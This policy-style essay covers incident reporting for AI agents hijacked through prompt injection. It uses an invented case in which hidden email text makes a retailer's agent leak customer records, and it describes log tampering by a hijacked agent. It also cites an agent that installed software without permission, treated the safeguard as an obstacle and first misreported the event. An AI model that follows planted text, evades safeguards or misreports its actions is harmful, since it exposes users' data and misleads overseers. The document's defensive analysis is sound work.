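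That question matters a lot to a shop with no security staff. The experts come from universities, research institutes, standards work and technology companies, including three from Snyk, a security company. None is listed as working for a retailer, a bank or a hospital. They are good judges of what an investigator would want, but probably worse judges of what an ordinary deployer can provide.

### The 2025 framework for finding causes

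Ezell and colleagues started with the possible causes of an incident and worked out what information would confirm them. Their 2025 framework has three kinds of cause. System factors, such as poor filtering of inputs, come from how the developer built the agent. Contextual factors, such as planted text and unnecessarily powerful tools, come from the task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

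The framework separates the causes of EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's office assistant, quite well. The scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious email or stop confidential data from leaving, and the assistant had access to an inbox that strangers could email. But Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether the model had misclassified the hidden commands as a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They would have needed the logs and the model's reasoning, and even written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

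The cognitive category is the least useful in hijacking reports. Nearly every hijacked agent has treated planted text as instructions rather than data, so recording that failure hardly distinguishes one case from another. The other two categories are more useful because they cover things a company can change.

The 2025 framework uses prompt injection as a recurring example and EchoLeak as its case study. It therefore gives security more attention than Pustozerova and colleagues imply in saying that it focuses on incidents unrelated to security. Their own proposal adds important details about memory, delegation and communication between agents. The 2025 framework is more useful for reproducing an attack, because its reports would include the exact model and system version and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

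The paper's most practical contribution is to separate what a company reports from what it keeps. The report would include a redacted log, the versions and basic information about the tools. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs, a history of changes to the system and the state of each tool before and after the incident, and would show them to investigators on request.

These proposals agree on much, but the field is small and they aren't fully independent. Carson Ezell is also a lead author of *FLARE-AI*, and two of the 23 experts, Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, worked on it too. Nobody has yet tested whether reports with these fields help investigators find causes faster.

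### A sample report for the leak

The invented report below combines the two proposals with details that the GDPR requires. The retailer finds the leak on Tuesday and fills in what it knows that day. The supplier adds the rest over the next two days. The last column shows who receives each entry. "Investigators" means the authorities, the supplier and the model developer.

| Field | Entry | Recipients |
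|---|---|---|
| Event | Email agent sent a file of customer records to an unknown address | Everyone |
| Data | Names, addresses and order histories of 4,000 customers | Authorities and supplier |
| Time | Sent Sunday, 11:52 p.m.; found Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Investigators |
| Product | Agent version 2.3; exact model version and settings attached | Everyone; attachment to investigators |
| Suspected cause | Indirect prompt injection; log supports this | Everyone |
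| Planted text | White text in an email about a late parcel | Everyone; exact wording to supplier and developer |
| Tools used | One database search; one outgoing email with an attachment | Everyone |
| Permissions | Agent's own default login, which opens every customer's orders | Everyone |
| Autonomy | Design allows sending without approval; nobody approved this email | Everyone |
| Delegation | Incoming email started the task; no other agents took part | Investigators |
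| Memory | No changes found | Investigators |
| Repeat tests | Worked in 11 of 20 runs with invented customers | Investigators |
| Likely harm | Convincing phishing emails to the 4,000 customers | Authorities |
| Action taken | Retailer cut off database access on Tuesday at 10:20 a.m. | Everyone |
| Still unknown | Whether other firms received the same email | Everyone |

The retailer can fill in the entries for the event, the data, the times and the action taken without knowing about AI. The supplier provides most of the technical entries. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to keep an inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. A supplier with such an inventory could fill in the tools and permissions within minutes.

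The suspected cause is the entry most likely to be missing from an ordinary breach notification. The retailer can safely mark it as provisional, because the GDPR does not penalize reporting something that turns out not to be a breach.

The other 300 firms don't need the whole report. The supplier could send them a short warning:

> An attacker has used hidden text in an email to make version 2.3 of the agent send out customer records. Disconnect the agent from your order database now. Then check its sent mail for attachments to addresses you don't recognise.

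### Private data and trade secrets

A complete log of the leak would contain the 4,000 customers' records that the attacker stole, so sending it to the supplier, the developer and two authorities would spread the data further. Ezell and colleagues' redacted logs avoid most of this problem. To repeat the attack, the supplier needs the planted email and the settings, but it can use invented customers, as the researcher did.

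Pustozerova and colleagues would match the level of detail to the report's purpose, so a public report would contain less than one for an investigator or a court. They prefer fixed categories to free-text descriptions, which can easily identify someone. Each category has to be broad enough to contain a fair number of reports, such as "retail" rather than "online clothing shop in Luxembourg", which might reveal the victim.

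Publishing only totals can still reveal who reported an incident. Suppose a regulator publishes a category once it contains five reports. A competitor could file four false ones, wait for the total to appear and conclude that the fifth came from the only other company in that line of business. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about this kind of trick, called a Sybil attack. Checking who files each report would make such attacks harder but would also exclude anonymous reporters.

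Suppliers also worry that a report will reveal how their agents work. An attacker might hijack an agent just to force its owner to file a report full of confidential details. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine sensitive systems on the company's premises or through restricted access, which would keep confidential details out of the report. This is reasonable for serious cases, but it requires investigators with technical skills that regulators may lack.

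The trade secrets objection is much weaker against a warning to customers. The 300 firms need to know the version number, the dangerous permission and how to turn that permission off. The supplier will eventually have to tell them all of this to keep them safe.

### Tampered records and misleading accounts

A hijacked agent might alter the evidence. If it can write to its own log, an attacker can plant text instructing it to delete the entry about the customer records. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store the context in a form that nobody can secretly change, although they consider doing this efficiently an unsolved problem. Companies can already build a basic version by having the ordinary software around the model copy each input and action to storage that the agent has no permission to edit.

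That protects what the log contains, but an attacker who knows which fields companies record may look for a method that leaves nothing suspicious in them. For example, a log of outgoing emails wouldn't show data sent out through a web address. Companies therefore have good reason to record every use of a tool, including uses that seem harmless.

An agent's account of an incident is a poor substitute for a log. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without permission after reading ordinary technical material, with no attacker involved. The agent first reported a technical failure and treated the safeguard that had stopped it as a problem to solve. In a later structured debrief, it called the event a policy violation. This was a single incident, but it shows how much an agent's account can depend on how someone asks. Investigators can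 use such an account as a lead to check against the log.

A report that includes the planted email could also hijack an authority's AI assistant, because the email still contains the attacker's instructions. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit agents that file or analyse reports. The risk is plausible, since Hugging Face used AI tools to investigate its break-in. The report should include the email's exact wording as a separate, clearly labelled file, and any AI system that reads that file should have no access to email or other reports.

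### How long to keep the logs

In the disclosure example, the researcher published 90 days after first telling the supplier. A firm that learns of the flaw from the publication, and keeps its agent's logs for 30 days, can't check the first 60 of those 90 days for attacks. It may still have the emails from that period, unless the agent deleted them, but it won't have the record of what the agent did with them.

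Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Such agreements protect privacy, but they leave the developer with no record to contribute after a hijacking.

The AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who gradually alters an agent's memory might remain undetected for longer than that. The Act also doesn't require the logs to include tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Even this minimum doesn't apply to ordinary agents like the retailer's.

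Ezell and colleagues would keep logs for a default period and extend it as soon as an investigation seems likely. They would also keep logs longer for agents that can do more damage, such as those that can make purchases from a user's account. Storage costs shouldn't be a serious obstacle for an agent that handles mainly text. If the retailer's agent processed 500 emails a day and generated 80 kilobytes of logs for each, six months of logs would take up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Agents that work from screenshots would need far more storage.

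Privacy is a better reason to delete logs, since attackers would want six months of customers' emails and orders. The retailer could delete the full text after a month or two and keep a much smaller record for a year, listing the time, the versions, the tools used, the addresses that received email and the reference numbers of the orders the agent opened. That record would still show whose data had leaked, though it wouldn't include the planted text.

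## What older reporting systems achieved and cost

The EU's duty to report exploited products is less than three months old, and nobody has yet measured whether it prevents attacks. Breach notification, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties are much older, so researchers have had time to study their effects.

### Breach notices and identity theft

American states passed their breach notification laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare how identity theft complaints changed in a state after it adopted a law with how they changed elsewhere over the same period. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, they used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, between 2002 and 2009. Their method controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. They estimated that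 the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

Earlier drafts gave lower figures. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports an estimate of 2%, from data ending in 2007. A later draft by Romanosky and colleagues put the effect at 5.7%. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 2% seems to refer to all identity theft, not just theft caused by company breaches. Those breaches caused at most about 30% of the thefts whose cause was known, and 5.7% of 30% is 1.7%.

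Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. Many victims never complain, and in one survey 56% didn't know how the thief had got their data. A breach letter may prompt some people to complain, which would hide part of a law's benefit. Counting breaches would have been worse, because a new reporting law makes the recorded number rise even if the real number falls. Recorded hijackings will probably also rise once reporting is required, whether or not attacks become more common.

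The average may combine effective and ineffective laws. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes an article that criticises scholars for treating all these laws as if they only required companies to notify consumers. Some also require companies to inform regulators or credit agencies, and the laws differ in who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before companies have to report a breach.

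A breach law can reduce identity theft because people who receive a notice can cancel cards or freeze their credit, and because companies may improve their security to avoid having to send notices. A notice would do little for the victims of the retailer's leak, since they can't cancel an order history. The most they could do is distrust emails that mention their orders.

The other 300 firms running the agent could do much more with a warning, because they can cut its access to their databases the same afternoon. The best evidence that firms act on warnings is a study by Zhuang and colleagues, cited in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024). The study found that companies improved their security after someone told them about their own vulnerabilities.

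### Whether customers punish a breach

Hydari and colleagues found little sign that customers punished Home Depot for a data breach by switching to its main rival, Lowe's. They were testing an assumption that supporters of breach laws often make, that companies invest in security because they fear losing customers. Criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American chain of DIY stores, in 2014. The researchers examined debit card sales at 302 stores over 20 weeks around the disclosure. Of these stores, 188 had a Lowe's within three miles and 114 did not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen further at the stores near a Lowe's, but the estimated difference was close to zero.

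The paper's conclusion that breach laws may be ineffective goes further than this evidence supports. The margin of error for sales includes a fall of about 16%, although the figures for store visits make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison also can't detect a loss of customers that was equal across all stores. It covers only one retailer, whose customers may have cared more about the price of paint than about a card their bank would replace.

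The agent's supplier probably has more to fear than Home Depot did, because a firm that receives a warning can cancel its subscription. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that software makers' share prices fall when someone announces a vulnerability in their products. Fear of losing customers could lead a supplier to build safer agents, but it could also lead it to conceal hijackings.

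### How publication affects patching

There is stronger evidence that publishing a flaw leads the software's supplier to release a patch sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied vulnerability records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. They estimated that publication made a supplier nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a supplier had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, publication would raise it to about 2.5%, and the median wait would fall from 69 days to about 28.

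But finders choose when to publish. Some publish because the supplier is stalling, which makes publication look less effective than it is. Others wait until a patch is nearly ready, which makes it look more effective. The data also come from a period when suppliers shipped most software to customers instead of running it on their own servers.

Publication should put similar pressure on suppliers to fix the parts of an agent that they can, such as an unrestricted database login, and it did get Cline to remove its sorting agent. But pressure will not produce a model that never follows planted text. The supplier may just block the published wording and announce that it has fixed the problem.

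The usual objection to publishing before there is a patch, that it informs attackers while customers can do nothing, is weaker for hijacking because customers can remove a permission or turn the agent off. But they would have to act quickly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that, among attacks for which a working demonstration was public, 88% began within 48 hours of its release. A shop that reads its security warnings once a week could easily be too late. That speed is another reason to keep the planted email private.

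### What bug bounties buy

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. Each programme cost under $200,000 a year, which compared well with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. The study counted the flaws found but did not measure how many attacks the programmes prevented. Some of the flaws might never have been exploited, and others might have been found without the bounties.

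Bounty programs also take staff time to check reports, in addition to the payments. The open-source project curl, whose data-transfer software is used in a huge number of products, ran a bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. Stenberg, curl's founder, reports that it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. But the project had received almost 600 reports by September 2025 (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Only about one in seven led to a confirmed vulnerability, and checking any of them could take several members of the security team hours or days.

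The Gray Swan contest showed that money can persuade people to look for hijackings. A bounty is less useful if the supplier has too few staff to check the results, or pays for new wordings that exploit a problem it already knows about.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. Similarly, the supplier of the retailer's agent can warn its own customers about a planted email, but not other suppliers' customers.

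The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 because it had no power to punish anyone. Its staff remove identifying details, publish many of the reports and alert the authorities to hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

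NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem can't show how common it is. The reports are voluntary and NASA doesn't verify them, so an increase could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. Aviation gets its accident rates from a separate, compulsory system, which records nearly every crash, and from the number of hours flown. A voluntary scheme for agent hijackings would have the same limitation, without complete counts of serious hijackings or of the tasks that agents perform to make up for it. It is also hard to say how many crashes NASA's scheme has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

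The scheme would suit near misses with AI agents. Suppose an employee at the retailer notices that the agent has drafted a reply with 4,000 customers' records attached, and stops it from being sent. A confidential report could help other firms, and if the employer couldn't find out, the employee might also admit to having approved similar messages without looking at them.

Two features of aviation reporting are harder to copy. Pilots have a personal reason to report because doing so can protect their licences, but a retailer that faces no penalty for a near miss gains little from immunity. Attackers can also learn from published reports, a risk that doesn't arise with hazards such as mountains. Staff running a reporting scheme for hijackings would therefore have to remove the wording of each attack as well as the names.

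### Too many reports in 2026

Reports can't prevent harm unless somebody has time to check and act on them. Cornelißen writes that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026, a share that has stayed stable.

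The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. NIST (2026) reports that it did this for nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April, NIST has therefore added details promptly only to records that meet its priority criteria. It also moved its backlog of records from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

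The NVD would probably give a CVE record for the retailer's agent low priority, because the supplier is small and the agent isn't critical software. If the retailer uses a security tool that depends on the NVD's product lists, the tool might then miss the record. The supplier can reduce this risk by including the affected versions and a severity score when it requests a CVE number.

The CVE Program published notes from a July forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, for which more than 700 people registered. Some participants said they were getting at least ten times as many reports as before, and many described backlogs and burnout, though a minority reported no meaningful change. The main bottleneck was triage, or deciding which reports are real, new and important. Obviously bad AI-written reports were becoming rarer, but incorrect reports now often looked professional, so they took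 longer to reject. The organisers called their survey a beta test, and a forum on this subject probably attracted the people who were struggling most.

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the forum that the growth in CVE records was not a catastrophe, because the programme exists to name flaws and only a small fraction of them need urgent action. That is a fair point about risk, but somebody still has to find that fraction. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One partly answered this by saying that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it. The supplier of the retailer's agent, for example, could often restrict the database login in less time than it would spend arguing about how often the email works.

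Better reports wouldn't solve the problem either. Curl stopped paying for vulnerabilities partly to discourage bad reports, but by April Stenberg was describing a "high volume high quality flood". The project received three or four reports a week in September 2025. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026, about ten arrived each day after one weekend that month. On 5 November, an automated email from an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities at once (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The service rated 44 of them low severity. The project had asked for the scan, and many of the reports came with suggested patches, but people still had to check them all.

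People can also get more warnings than they can read. Romanosky and colleagues mention the legal scholar Fred Cate's argument that consumers may stop paying attention if they get too many breach notices. Firms that use AI agents could do the same. A shop owner will probably act on one message a year telling him to disconnect his agent, but not on a weekly message about new wording that fooled someone's test copy of an agent.

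### How many reports hijackings would add

By mid-November, databases listed 29 CVE records labelled as prompt injection. The label misses many cases, but even 20 times as many would be only about 0.6% of the 100,000 records published this year. The high volume comes mostly from ordinary flaws that people found with AI, rather than flaws in AI agents, so adding hijackings would not overwhelm the CVE programme if it counted them sensibly.

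Contestants in the Gray Swan competition succeeded 8,648 times. If each successful wording had received its own CVE number, that one contest would have added nearly 9% to the year's total. But the contest had only 41 scenarios, so if each revealed one missing limit on what an agent could do, reporting the missing limits instead would have produced at most 41 reports. An automated attacker can write thousands of new wordings overnight without giving the agent any new database logins to misuse.

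The duty to report actual attacks also needs a threshold. Suppose an attacker sends one planted email a week to each of the 301 firms using the retailer's agent, and 2% of the emails result in stolen customer records. The table shows how many reports different rules would produce in a year if nobody fixed the agent.

| What the rule covers | Reports in a year | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every planted email, including failures | 15,652 | Emails that nobody noticed |
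| Every hijacking that does harm | About 313 | The flaw, until somebody suffers from it |
| Each newly found design flaw | 1 | How often attackers exploit the flaw |

Reporting every attempt would make the important cases hard to find, although a firm should still keep failed attempts in its logs. Reporting only harm would greatly reduce the workload, but the warning would come too late for the first victim. It would also have excluded six of the seven hijacking flaws that researchers disclosed between 2025 and 2026, including EchoLeak, because only Cline's is known to have led to harm.

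Reporting new design flaws would cover those cases, but suppliers couldn't simply ignore minor flaws. The curl project considered rejecting all low-severity reports, and Stenberg (2026) explains why it didn't in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. If the project denies a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and another organisation can assign one. MITRE says such disputes are common when suppliers assign numbers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. To reduce the total workload, a threshold therefore has to be in the programme's own rules.

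Since 26 October, curl has instead asked researchers to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, where more people can help check and fix them. It keeps only the more serious ones private. Over 90% of its submissions in recent years fell below the new threshold. Publishing the minor flaws gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. A supplier of AI agents could adopt the same policy if researchers left out the planted text.

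Severity scores are a poor basis for such a threshold because reporters have an incentive to exaggerate. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem, and speakers at the CVE forum warned that AI tools also inflate severity. A better threshold would use questions whose answers someone can check, such as whether a stranger's email can make the agent send out other people's data.

The CVE Program already uses a similar test in its pilot for AI developers, who may not assign a CVE number to a flaw without real-world security relevance. Applied to hijacking, the test would cover the retailer's agent even before anyone attacked it. A rule would also have to define a "new" design flaw as a missing limit that nobody has reported in that product. Otherwise, suppliers could dismiss every report as a known problem.
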